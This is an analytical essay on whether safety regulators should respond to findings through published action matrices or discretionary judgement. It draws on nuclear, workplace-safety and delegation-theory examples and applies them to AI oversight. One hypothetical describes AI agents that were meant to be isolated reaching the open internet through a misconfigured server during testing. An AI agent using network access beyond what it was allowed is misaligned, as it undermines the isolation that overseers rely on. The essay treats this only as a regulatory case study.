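# Fixed matrices or discretionary judgement: how regulators should scale their responses to AI safety findings

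## What a regulator decides when a safety finding comes in

Safety regulators are public bodies that check whether firms keep the risks of a hazardous activity within legal limits. The activity may be running a reactor, a bank or a chemical plant or, in the last few years, training and releasing large AI models. A finding is a documented safety problem in a system or in its developer's conduct, and it can come from an inspection, test, audit or incident. Most findings are small, but a few justify shutting something down. Regulators therefore use a graduated response, which escalates from a request for information to extra inspections, binding orders and finally a ban.

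A regulator can choose its response to a finding in two basic ways. It can use a fixed matrix, which is a published table that sets the response for each level and number of findings, or it can rely on discretionary judgement, where an official chooses the response case by case within broad legal limits. A table is usually meant to ensure that two firms with the same problem get the same treatment, while discretion is usually meant to let an official take account of things the table's drafters didn't foresee. Hardly any regulator relies on one method alone, partly because deciding how hard to respond involves four decisions, and a table normally settles only one of them.

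### Four decisions

When a safety finding comes in, a regulator makes four decisions. It screens the issue to decide whether it counts as a finding at all, rates its significance, chooses a response, and decides whether to allow a departure from the normal response. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's commercial reactors, has set out all four in unusual detail.

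Screening starts with what the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) calls an "issue of concern", an observation that might bear on safety or security. It becomes a "performance deficiency" only if the licensee, the firm that holds the operating licence, failed to meet a legal requirement or a standard it had set for itself, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. It becomes a finding only if it is also more than minor. Staff therefore exercise a good deal of judgement before they consult a rating table, and the NRC seems uneasy about this. In a revision that took effect in May 2026, it removed its old questions and worked examples for telling minor problems from larger ones, and moved the decision into its more structured rating procedure to reduce subjectivity. However, *Issue Screening* also lets staff drop an issue when the rules are ambiguous, the answer would take considerable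 effort, and the problem would be of very low significance at most. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means that staff sometimes estimate how serious a problem is before they have established that it is one.

A finding's significance is its rated seriousness on a stated scale. The NRC uses four colours, from green (very low) to red (high), and for many findings it bases the colour on the estimated increase in the risk of reactor core damage. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), an inspector normally makes the first rating, and a panel reviews any finding that looks worse than green and decides its rating.

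The fixed matrix applies only when the regulator chooses its response, and even then it leaves room for judgement. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) defines the agency's Action Matrix as a table of performance levels, each with a range of actions. In the column one short of "unacceptable performance", the NRC must carry out a large extra inspection, but the only mandatory regulatory action is a letter recording what the licensee has promised to do. Officials must consider the heavier options, including an order to shut the plant, but may decide against all of them. The matrix also contains an aggregation rule, by which several lesser findings add up to a stronger response. More than one finding of moderate significance puts a reactor in the same column as a single finding of high significance.

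A deviation is an authorised, recorded departure from the response that a matrix prescribes. At the NRC, a regional office starts one with a memorandum stating the required actions, the proposed alternative and the reasons for it. The director of the reactor office concurs, the Executive Director for Operations approves, and the NRC informs its commissioners and normally publishes the memorandum. The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* page, last updated in March 2021, lists 23 deviations since 2000, some of which strengthened the response while others softened it.

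### From pure discretion to an automatic trigger

Regulatory systems differ in how much they bind the official who chooses the response. The least binding is pure discretion, where a statute lists the available powers and the official picks one.

Guidelines bind regulators a little more. Inspectors at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), can order a firm to fix a problem by a deadline (an improvement notice), order it to stop an activity (a prohibition notice), or seek a prosecution. They choose using a model that compares the actual risk with the legal standard and bases an expected action on the gap. HSE's *The Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* describes the model to the public as a guide and "not a strict set of rules". HSE's *Enforcement decision*, guidance for inspectors, describes it as too simple to capture every nuance and treats it as crucial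 that the model's boundaries do not limit inspectors' discretion. An inspector who plans something other than the expected action discusses it with a line manager and records why.

In a presumptive matrix, the result in the table applies unless a named official departs from it and records the reason. The plainest example is the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Grid* (2025), which bases criminal sentences on the severity of the offence and the offender's criminal history. For intentional second-degree murder with a history score of zero, the grid gives 306 months, and the judge may choose any sentence from 261 to 367 months without departing from the guidelines. According to the text published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a judge should go outside that range only when "substantial and compelling circumstances can be identified and articulated". The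 NRC's matrix is also presumptive, because it has a deviation procedure.

Minnesota's guidelines and HSE's model are both formally advisory, but they differ in what they require of someone who wants to depart from them. An HSE inspector must give a reason that a manager accepts, while a Minnesota judge is expected to point to something exceptional. The procedure for departing is therefore a better guide than the label to how much discretion an arrangement allows.

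A matrix with no departure procedure constrains the regulator even more, and an automatic trigger constrains it most, because a consequence follows as soon as a measured quantity crosses a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. Its main AI example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. The EU's AI Act by default classes a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. The Act still leaves room for judgement, since the regulator can consider other measures, such as capability tests or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model that falls below the threshold.

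### One finding, handled twice

In a hypothetical case, a developer has told its regulator that it tests AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks with little supervision) on machines with no internet connection. An auditor finds in the network logs that for nine days a server meant for downloading software packages also passed requests to the open internet. The agents used it to look up documentation. The auditor finds no sign in the logs that they affected anyone else's systems.

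Suppose first that the regulator has a presumptive matrix with four levels. At level 1, the developer repairs the fault on its own. At level 2, the regulator inspects the repair. At level 3, the developer stops all tests of that kind until an outside expert confirms that the machines are isolated. At level 4, the regulator halts development of the model.

Officials must first decide whether this counts as a finding. If the law requires only accurate reports, the breach is the false statement, not the open connection. If the promise of isolation appears only in the developer's own safety policy, a regulator using the NRC's definition could still count breaking it as a finding, because that definition covers self-imposed standards. HSE, by contrast, would expect no enforcement action against a firm that complies with the law, even if some risk remains. The developer will probably argue that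 "no internet connection" never covered the package server.

Rating the finding is harder. One official might choose level 2 based on what the agents did, while another chooses level 3 based on what agents with those skills could have done in nine days. Both readings are reasonable unless the scale specifies which of the two counts. The NRC's scale measures the risk added by the faulty condition, including how long the condition lasted, whether or not an accident followed. But the NRC bases that number on decades of reactor risk modelling. Bommasani and colleagues describe the science of AI evaluation as still immature, so an AI regulator would be putting more weight on a less reliable figure.

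Once the level is settled, choosing the response takes no time. An awkward side effect is that everyone with a stake in the outcome argues about the level instead. A developer that wants to keep its tests running has a strong reason to argue for level 2.

Suppose the matrix calls for an inspection in three weeks, but the regulator then learns that the developer will run the same tests on Monday with a much stronger model. The inspection would come too late, so a named senior official departs from the matrix, orders the developer to stop, and publishes the reasons.

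Under discretionary judgement, the same official reads the audit, telephones the developer, hears about Monday and orders the stop that afternoon, making all four decisions as one. This is certainly faster and may well be better. But there is no separate rating for anyone to check, and no prescribed response to compare the decision with. If a rival developer received a mild letter for the same lapse last year, the only link between the two cases is the official's memory, unless another law requires written reasons. A persuasive developer could also have talked the official down to a letter during the call, and the file would look much the same.

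### Capability, conduct and harm

The invented case includes three kinds of fact that people often confuse when discussing AI regulation. Capability is what a model can do, conduct is what its developer did or failed to do, and harm is damage that has already occurred.

| Input | In the invented case | When it becomes known | Who mainly responds today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well the agents could break into other systems | After training, once someone tests the model | The developer, under its own safety framework |
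| Conduct | The developer reported a closed network and ran an open one | When someone checks the records | A public authority, where the law imposes a duty |
| Harm | None known | After an accident or after release | Public authorities with existing powers, and the courts |

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards chosen in advance. The developer therefore usually measures its own model's capabilities, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and carries out the response. The division between developers and regulators is not strict, because the AI Act also lets a public regulator consider capability tests, and a developer will often be the first to act when its own model causes damage.

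The NRC's rating procedure combines conduct and danger. If a pump breaks because of an inadequate maintenance procedure, the finding is the inadequate procedure, and the NRC rates it by the danger the broken pump created. If a dangerous condition exists but no licensee failed at anything, the rating procedure does not apply and the NRC has to use other channels, such as writing a new rule. AI would regularly produce cases like this. For example, a model may turn out far better at intrusion than anyone could have predicted, although its developer followed every rule. A matrix based on conduct would not cover that case, while a capability threshold would miss a developer that lies about a weak model.

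The NRC also has a separate enforcement process, outside the colour scheme, for wilful violations, violations with actual consequences, and violations that impede its work. This process can end in a fine. If the developer in the invented case knew about the open connection when it filed its report, its false statement would probably belong in this process, even if the open connection did no harm during the nine days.

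### Six tests

Any arrangement on this range can be judged by six criteria. HSE's enforcement policy statement commits its inspectors to some of them, including proportionality, consistency and accountability.

Proportionality means that the response grows with the seriousness of the finding, but ranking all responses on a single scale of severity hides their different purposes. HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* rejects the idea that a notice is a lesser substitute for a prosecution. A notice secures compliance and a prosecution holds the firm to account, so a serious case may need both.

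Consistency means that similar findings get similar responses, whichever official handles them. In the NRC's version, crossing a threshold should mean something similar each time and lead the agency to consider a similar range of actions. Noise, the unwanted variation in judgements between officials or occasions, can undermine this consistency. Bias is a separate fault, the average error in those judgements. A table that is too lenient for everybody is heavily biased even though it has little noise.

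Speed is the time from discovery to response. The NRC aims to issue its final rating of a potentially serious finding within 255 days of identifying it. That is more than eight months, long enough for an AI developer to replace the model the finding was about.

Both firms and officials can game a scheme. Bommasani and colleagues warn, based on an earlier New York AI rule, that a policy may fail through widespread "null compliance" if firms decide for themselves whether it covers them. A firm that publishes nothing may be breaking such a rule or may have judged itself exempt, and an outsider cannot tell which. Officials can game a scheme by choosing the action first and filling in the form afterwards. HSE forbids its inspectors to do this under any circumstances, which suggests that some are tempted to.

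Accountability means that an outsider can learn who made a decision and why. Written reasons do not guarantee this, because a regulator can keep them confidential. The NRC normally publishes its deviation memoranda, but HSE treats its completed decision forms as legally privileged and does not disclose them outside the agency.

The last test is how well an approach fits a fast-changing technology. The amount of danger that a given score or finding indicates can drift over time. This is already happening with training compute, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of operations. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update its value. Such changes make regulation less consistent. If a regulator revises its table every quarter, two developers with identical findings in March and July may get different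 responses.

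## What theory says about fixed rules and discretion

Frequent revision also takes staff time, and the standard economic account of rules starts with such costs. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguished rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, leaves that decision to a judge or official afterwards. A fixed matrix is a rule in this sense, while an official using discretionary judgement applies a standard.

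A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to work out answers for cases that may never arise. A standard takes more work to use, because officials have to work out the answer every time, and so do firms that want to stay within the law. A rule therefore makes more sense the more often the same kind of case comes up. Suppose a table takes 3,000 more staff hours to draft than a general duty, and each finding takes 10 hours to resolve under the table and 60 under the duty. The table makes up for its extra drafting time after 60 findings. If it stays valid for three years, 20 findings a year are enough, but if staff have to redraft it from scratch every six months, they need 120 a year. An AI regulator that oversees a handful of developers may never see that many.

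This calculation leaves out how rules affect firms' conduct. Kaplow argues that when people can cheaply find out what the law requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect it. A table that a developer's engineers read before they design a test could therefore be worth its cost even if the regulator seldom applies it.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can have dozens of fine categories, and an official applying a standard may in practice sort cases into two or three rough ones. So the common complaint that rules are crude, when applied to a particular table, is partly an argument for a more detailed table.

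### How much latitude to give an official

Economists use delegation models to study how far a legislature should trust its officials. In these models, a superior chooses the range of responses open to an official, who knows more about the case but wants something slightly different. The superior can't pay bonuses for good decisions. More latitude lets the official use that knowledge, but also lets the official's bias affect the outcome. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the problem to Bengt Holmström, who proved in 1977 that in a simple version, the superior does best to set an interval and let the official choose freely within it.

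Suppose severities from 0 to 10 are equally likely, the ideal response equals the severity, and an official who knows each severity exactly always wants to respond 2 points too harshly. The best limit is then a cap of 8. Under this cap, the official follows their own preference up to severity 6 and responds with 8 to everything worse. Severities from 6 to 10 average 8, so 8 is the best single response to that group. In general, the best cap is 10 minus the bias. At a bias of 5, the superior might as well prescribe a response of 5 to everything. If the official is too lenient, the superior should set a minimum response instead, which is 2 for a bias of 2.

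Later work extended this result beyond the simple case. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, gave conditions under which an interval is best, and showed that they hold when the official's preferences are close enough to the superior's. In their *Relational Delegation* (2004), a long-lived superior deals with a series of short-lived officials, and for small biases the best scheme again lets the officials decide freely up to a threshold. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, considered a superior who doesn't know what the official wants and plans for the worst case. Intervals remain best when responses lie on a single scale, and the superior's uncertainty can justify more latitude, even allowing responses the superior would never choose. When there are only a few possible severities, as with the NRC's four colours, a slightly larger bias doesn't generally shrink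 the best range to allow (Anesi and Seidmann, *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*).

In the classical models the official already knows the facts, but in Ball and Gao's model the official has to make an effort to learn them. If the official's bias is small, the superior should rule out the harshest responses and also the response that the official would choose without investigating. For example, an inspector who would otherwise send a warning letter whenever the facts are unclear would have to choose between closing the file and doing something serious, and so would have a good reason to read the logs first. The drawback is that the letter is unavailable when it is the right response. When the effort required is within a certain range, Ball and Gao find that the superior does better with a slightly biased official than with an unbiased one, because the biased official's default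 differs from the superior's own and the superior loses less by forbidding it.

Paperwork is a milder restraint than a ban. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, model a superior who can attach tedious procedures to some choices. They assume the procedures are pure waste and the superior ultimately pays for them through higher salaries. Even so, in their main example, if the outcome matters more to the superior than to the official, the best contract requires no paperwork for low responses and increasingly more for higher ones. If the official cares at least as much, a simple cap on responses is better. This gives some reason to make deviations laborious, as the NRC does with its memoranda and chain of approvals, though the extra work will also discourage some justified deviations.

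### A worked comparison of errors

These models assume that the official makes no random mistakes, and they don't compare the official with a table. A small calculation can allow for random mistakes and make that comparison. Severity is again spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the ideal response equals severity. The measure of performance is mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between the actual and ideal response, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

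A fixed matrix with four equal bands, each 2.5 points wide, assigns every finding the response for the midpoint of its band, so findings of severity 5.1 and 7.4 both get a response of 6.25. If severities are spread evenly within each band, the mean squared error is the band width squared divided by 12, which here is 2.5²/12, or about 0.52.

Suppose an official responds 0.5 too harshly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 around that average. Squared bias and squared noise add up, so the official's error is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89, which is worse than the matrix's. Removing the bias would leave an error of 0.64, which is still worse. With three bands instead of four, however, the matrix's error would be 0.93, and the biased official would do slightly better. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured both bias and noise in real officials.

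The delegation models suggest a compromise in which the table fixes the band and the official chooses freely within it. If the band is always right, it rules out the largest mistakes, and the official's error falls from 0.89 to about 0.54, almost the same as the matrix's. An unbiased official with the same noise would have an error of about 0.42 within the band, lower than that of either the matrix or the same official without limits.

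The comparison changes if the danger behind a given score has risen by an amount d since the regulator wrote the matrix. Its responses are then too low by d on average, and its error becomes 0.52 + d². An official who notices the rise and adjusts for it still has an error of 0.89. The official does better once d exceeds about 0.61, which takes about six months if danger rises by 0.1 a month.

| Months since the table was right | Matrix | Official who notices the drift | Harsh official who misses it | Lenient official who misses it |
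|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| 12 | 1.96 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 3.53 |

The last two columns show that the results depend heavily on whether the official notices the drift. A lenient official who misses it never does as well as the matrix. A harsh official who misses it starts to do better than the matrix in under four months, but only by luck, because the growing danger offsets the excess severity.

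Regular revision reduces the table's error. If staff reset it completely at fixed intervals shorter than about ten and a half months, its average error stays below the official's, although the official would still do better in the last months of a long interval. This assumes that the staff can measure the drift, which is the same skill the official needs.

The matrix's error is 0.52 if every rating is perfect. In practice, the person who rates a finding's significance may have the same bias of 0.5 and noise of 0.8 as someone using discretion. That adds roughly 0.89, for a total of 1.41. This total is a little too high, because nobody can rate a finding above the top band. Allowing for that gives about 1.19, which is still clearly worse than the 0.89 for discretion alone. A matrix therefore reduces error only if the rating is more reliable than the judgement it replaces. Reactor regulators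 can make a decent case that their ratings are, but an AI regulator would find that much harder.

### Risk matrices and their ranking errors

Many organisations produce their ratings with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a label such as "low" or "high" in each cell. A fixed matrix is a different tool that uses the rating to set the response, so a fault in the risk matrix affects every response that follows.

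The risk analyst Tony Cox published the best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, in 2008. Cox argues that typical grids have poor resolution and can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Grids can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. This problem is worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more likely problems tend to do less damage. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that a random ranking can then be better than the grid's, and that such mixtures of frequent small problems and rare large ones are quite common.

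A four-cell grid is enough to show the effect. Likelihood counts as high above 0.5, and damage counts as high above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A finding is rated "high" if both are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is. Expected harm is likelihood times damage.

| Finding | Likelihood | Damage | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.65 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 3.5 | 1.40 | Low |
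| C | 0.10 | 6.5 | 0.65 | Medium |

B has more than twice the expected harm of either A or C, but gets the lowest rating. All three lie on a line along which likelihood falls steadily from 0.75 at no damage to zero at a damage of 7.5. The grid wrongly orders every pair of findings on that line that have different ratings, whereas ordering them at random would get half of the pairs right on average.

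Adding labels together makes this worse, because it treats them as quantities when they only give an order. Under a rule that two mediums count as one high, A and C together would get the strongest response, although their combined expected harm of 1.30 is less than B's alone.

Cox's minimum requirement, which he calls weak consistency, is that every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. The four-cell grid passes this test because "high" findings have an expected harm of at least 2.5 and "low" findings have at most 2.5. The grid still gets B wrong, because weak consistency doesn't restrict the middle rating.

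Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, defends matrices and argues that they can be very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. He accepts that they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. In another article, he objects that Cox's only table of consequences was a poor example and that Cox grouped probabilities without describing them in words. Better descriptions would probably help two raters agree on a cell, but they wouldn't correct the example above, where the likelihoods and damages are exact and the error comes from the cells themselves.

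The obvious remedy is to estimate expected harm as a single number and divide its range into bands, which is close to what the NRC does with its colours. But this requires a credible estimate of likelihood, which an AI regulator may not have.

### How firms respond to a rule

The error calculation takes the findings as given, but they depend partly on how careful firms are, and firms decide that partly by predicting what the regulator will do. If a matrix's ratings are reliable, a firm can look up the response in advance. With the official whose noise is 0.8, responses to two identical findings would differ by about 0.9 on average, so firms could plan less precisely.

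Firms can also exploit the boundaries between a matrix's bands. If a developer persuades the rater to score a finding 4.9 instead of 5.1, the response in the four-band matrix falls from 6.25 to 3.75. An official who responds in proportion to severity would reduce it by only 0.2. Matrices therefore encourage firms to spend money on lawyers and favourable tests when a case is near a boundary, and the calculation does not include these effects.

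Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, affects both fixed tables and official discretion. Officials may grow more lenient through years of friendly contact with firms, so their bias would not stay at 0.5. A table doesn't drift like this, but the industry can influence the people who draft it, and a table that is 0.61 too lenient throughout loses its whole advantage over the official. The table's only protection is that outsiders can read it and complain.

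The strongest theoretical reason to limit discretion is deterrence. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker who makes the best choice at every moment can still get a worse result than one bound by a rule. The result holds even for an unbiased, well-informed policymaker, as long as people act on some expectation, however imprecise, of what the policymaker will do later.

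One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build unless a law forbids it, and the government then pays for the dams. If the government could credibly refuse to protect the houses, people would not build them and it would not have to pay for dams.

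In the formal model, people's decisions in the first period depend on the policy they expect in the second. Once the second period arrives, those decisions are in the past, so a policymaker looking for the best choice from then on ignores the policy's effect on them. Kydland and Prescott show that ignoring this effect is harmless only if expectations of the later policy don't influence the earlier decisions, or if changes in those decisions don't affect society's welfare. In their inflation example, a central bank keeps trying to lower unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. People come to expect the extra inflation, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no reduction in unemployment.

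Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the same reasoning to prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound. The reasoning applies at least as well to a developer that has spent heavily on training a model before an auditor finds a serious fault. With the money already spent and customers waiting, releasing the model with a few conditions may be the best option left. A developer that expects this has less reason to pay for precautions before training. A published rule against releasing any model with such a fault would give developers more reason to take those precautions, provided they believe the regulator will enforce it.

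This argument partly conflicts with the one from drift. Officials need to be able to depart from the table to cope with drift, but that same freedom lets them forgive a firm once the money is spent. A regulator could keep much of both benefits by making it easy to strengthen the table's response and hard to soften it. A rule can also take circumstances into account through conditions written in advance, but someone has to foresee which circumstances will matter.

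### The enforcement pyramid and its critics

In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government deals with the public as a whole, whereas safety regulators deal with the same few firms year after year. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite based their theory of enforcement on that fact in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They arrange a regulator's options in a pyramid, with persuasion, the most often used, at the base. Above it, in ascending order, are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence revocation. The regulator normally starts at the base, moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and moves back down when it reforms.

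Ayres and Braithwaite draw on the theory of repeated games, where two parties meet many times and each can reward or punish the other's last move. Persuasion takes few resources and keeps goodwill, and it works on firms that mostly want to comply. It works on other firms because the regulator can credibly threaten harsher measures. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want regulators to have a very severe final sanction, and expect that regulators who have one will rarely need to use it.

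Under a fixed matrix, the response depends on how serious the finding is, while under the pyramid it depends mainly on how the firm has behaved since the regulator raised it. Two developers with identical faults would therefore be treated differently under the pyramid if one repaired the fault and the other stalled. Supporters see this as fair because the second developer earned the harsher response. But the regulator has to judge who is cooperating, and a firm with a skilled compliance department may appear cooperative even when its safety work is poor.

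Robert Baldwin and Julia Black made further criticisms of escalation in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). If the danger is catastrophic, a regulator can't start with persuasion and wait to see whether it works, and may have to go straight to its harshest sanctions. Escalation also assumes that the firm is reacting to the regulator. If the firm is instead breaking the rules because of its internal culture or pressure from competitors, a stronger threat may change little. Returning to milder measures is difficult too, since a prosecution can destroy the trust that persuasion depends on.

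The first of these criticisms is particularly serious for AI. The pyramid relies on the regulator having repeated chances to respond, but if a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work), no later penalty can undo the release. For smaller lapses, such as late reports or incomplete test records, the regulator does get repeated chances, and it loses little by starting with a telephone call.

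Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the close relationships their approach needs also create opportunities for capture. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations, and the power to take action against firms if the regulator doesn't. This would help only if the groups had the expertise to follow the dispute and were not captured too.

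## The nuclear record of a fixed action matrix

The NRC's history is a partial test of this theory, because in April 2000 the agency replaced its managers' overall judgement of each plant with a published table. Under the older system, the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), managers periodically graded every plant in broad areas such as operations and maintenance. A separate meeting of senior managers decided which plants belonged on a watch list. Critics saw SALP as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the NRC's Executive Director for Operations to its commissioners.

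The NRC called the replacement the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP). According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2017), the ROP's designers wanted every input to have a threshold set in advance. Senior managers still met about the worst performers, but they now checked responses the matrix had already produced.

### From a broken pump to a colour

The ROP divides plant safety into seven "cornerstones". Four make up reactor safety: preventing events that could start an accident, maintaining the systems that would stop one, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, and preparing for emergencies. Two more cover the radiation exposure of workers and the public, and the last covers physical security. In each cornerstone, the NRC assigns a colour to inspection findings and to performance indicators, which are figures that licensees report every quarter. Any colour worse than Green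 can move a plant along the matrix.

For most equipment faults, the NRC's rating procedure divides the added risk of core damage into these bands:

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million |
| White | Above 1 and up to 10 in a million |
| Yellow | Above 10 and up to 100 in a million |
| Red | Above 100 in a million |

A second scale, for accidents that would release a lot of radiation early on, uses limits ten times lower.

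How long a fault lasted can decide the colour of the finding. Suppose losing a pump for a whole year would raise the core damage frequency by 100 in a million. If the pump was out for 3 days, the increase is 100 × 3/365, or about 0.8 in a million, and the finding is Green. After 30 days it is about 8 in a million, which is White, and after 60 days it is about 16, which is Yellow. Time spent repairing the pump counts too. A licensee facing a Yellow finding therefore has good reason to dispute which day the pump stopped working.

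No such number exists for a guard who falls asleep or a poor evacuation plan, so the NRC rates those findings with criteria written for each area. These criteria depend more on the drafters' judgement, and the NRC has changed them. King attributes part of the fall in serious findings since 2015 to a re-evaluation of the security thresholds.

If staff disagree about whether a problem is minor, Green or possibly worse, a review board must now decide how to screen it, and a headquarters director must approve the result. This should reduce inconsistency between inspectors, though it takes more time. A licensee can appeal a final rating, but the finding counts in the matrix until the NRC changes it.

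The NRC handles slow ratings by backdating them. If inspectors tell a licensee about a possible violation on 1 March, the NRC's 255-day target gives the agency until 11 November to decide the finding's colour. The finding then counts from 1 January, the start of the quarter in which the inspectors reported it. The NRC's assessment manual gives an example in which a plant has one Yellow finding that closes in the middle of the first quarter. Inspectors report another problem in March, and the NRC rates it Yellow near the end of June. Because the second finding counts as open from 1 January, when the first was still open, the plant moves into the second most serious column, even though the first closed months before the NRC rated the second. Backdating stops a licensee from gaining by delay, but the heavier inspection still starts late.

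### The five columns

Since May 2026 the matrix has worked like this:

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the licensee identified | Routine inspections |
| 2. Regulatory Response | Any other White inputs | An extra inspection of the licensee's analysis of the causes and its repairs |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One Yellow input | A larger inspection, including an independent check of how far the problem extends, and a public meeting with the regional head |
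| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | More than one Yellow input, or one Red | A broad inspection that includes safety culture, a letter recording the licensee's commitments, and normally a meeting with the commissioners |
| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will operate safely | An order to shut down |

"Safety culture" here means the attitudes and habits that determine whether staff put safety first and feel free to report problems. From Column 3 onwards, the NRC checks whether weaknesses in safety culture caused the individual faults.

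The NRC assigns plants to the first four columns by counting colours, but senior officials decide which plants belong in Column 5. The people who designed the matrix tried to write objective criteria for unacceptable performance and concluded that no measures were reliable enough. The NRC instead gives examples, such as repeated serious violations or a pattern of management failing to fix known problems. The agency thus relies on discretionary judgement for its most severe response, where an error in either direction does the most harm.

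A plant can't leave its column until the licensee has satisfied the inspectors who check the repair, however long that takes. If the plant is in Column 4, the licensee must also carry out the commitments in the plant's letter. Even then, regional officials may keep some of the extra oversight for up to two years.

The rules on timing also affect how findings add up. In 2017 the NRC normally counted a finding for at least four quarters, so it could combine with later ones. Under the current manual, a finding stops counting as soon as the licensee passes the extra inspection. A licensee that fixes problems quickly is therefore less likely to have several findings open at once, even if new faults keep appearing.

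### Twenty-three departures

The NRC's list of deviations shows how often officials found the response prescribed by the table unsuitable. It contains 23 deviations, all approved between August 2002 and February 2015 for a fleet of roughly 100 reactors, and none from the following six years. Seventeen increased oversight and six reduced it. Some were renewals. Indian Point in New York accounts for six of the increases, Davis-Besse in Ohio for three, and the neighbouring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey for two. Two of the Davis-Besse entries appear to describe the same extension, so the real total may be 22.

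Eleven of the 17 increases were for problems that hadn't produced a colour serious enough to justify the attention officials wanted. They included contaminated groundwater at Indian Point and Vermont Yankee, inattentive guards at Peach Bottom, and doubts about whether workers at Salem and Hope Creek felt free to raise safety concerns. In the other six, officials kept a closer watch on plants that were recovering from serious trouble. In response to those cases, the NRC rewrote its manual so that officials could continue some extra oversight without a deviation.

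The six reductions are more varied. In 2006, Waterford in Louisiana had a Red and a Yellow indicator, which called for the broad Column 4 inspection. Officials concluded that the true risk was only Green and applied the Column 1 response. A rule about problems that last too long called for moving Perry and Monticello to Column 4, but officials did not move them because they saw no sign of wider decline. At Point Beach, inspectors had already examined the fault, so the NRC waived a second inspection. Browns Ferry stayed in Column 3 partly because the regional office was too busy to inspect it in time. The NRC has withheld its memorandum on the remaining case, Oconee, for privacy reasons.

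About three in four deviations on this list made the response stronger, which gives little support to the fear, raised by Kydland and Prescott's argument, that officials will use their freedom to forgive firms. The list is weak evidence, however, because an official who wants to be lenient can argue for a lower colour earlier in the process, where it is less visible. The lack of recent entries is also hard to interpret. It is probably partly due to better plants, but the NRC also narrowed its definition of a deviation. By 2017, under its technical guidance, extra inspections of an emerging technical issue no longer counted as a deviation if the issue didn't reflect the licensee's performance. The guidance gave the deteriorating concrete at Seabrook as an example, although Seabrook's 2012 deviation is on the list.

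After each deviation, staff must describe its causes and recommend whether to change the guidance. This may be the most useful part of the procedure, because officials who depart from the table then help to correct it.

### What the matrix caught and missed

*Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025), which King's predecessor sent to the commissioners, reviewed the 84 findings worse than Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65% either became apparent on their own, for example when equipment failed, or were found through inspections after an event, follow-up of licensees' own reports, or an annual sample of how a plant handles its known problems. The other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. The rest of the routine programme of equipment inspections produced essentially none of the findings.

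These figures could mean that many routine equipment inspections add little and the NRC can safely cut them, or that inspectors find faults while they are still Green and licensees repair them before they grow. A count of serious findings can't distinguish between these explanations, because faults repaired early never become serious findings.

Few plants have moved far along the matrix in recent years. Gavrilas reports that only two entered Column 3 after 2016, and that no plant had reached it since 2015 by accumulating White inputs. For 2025, NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported 90 reactors in Column 1, five in Column 2 and none in a worse column.

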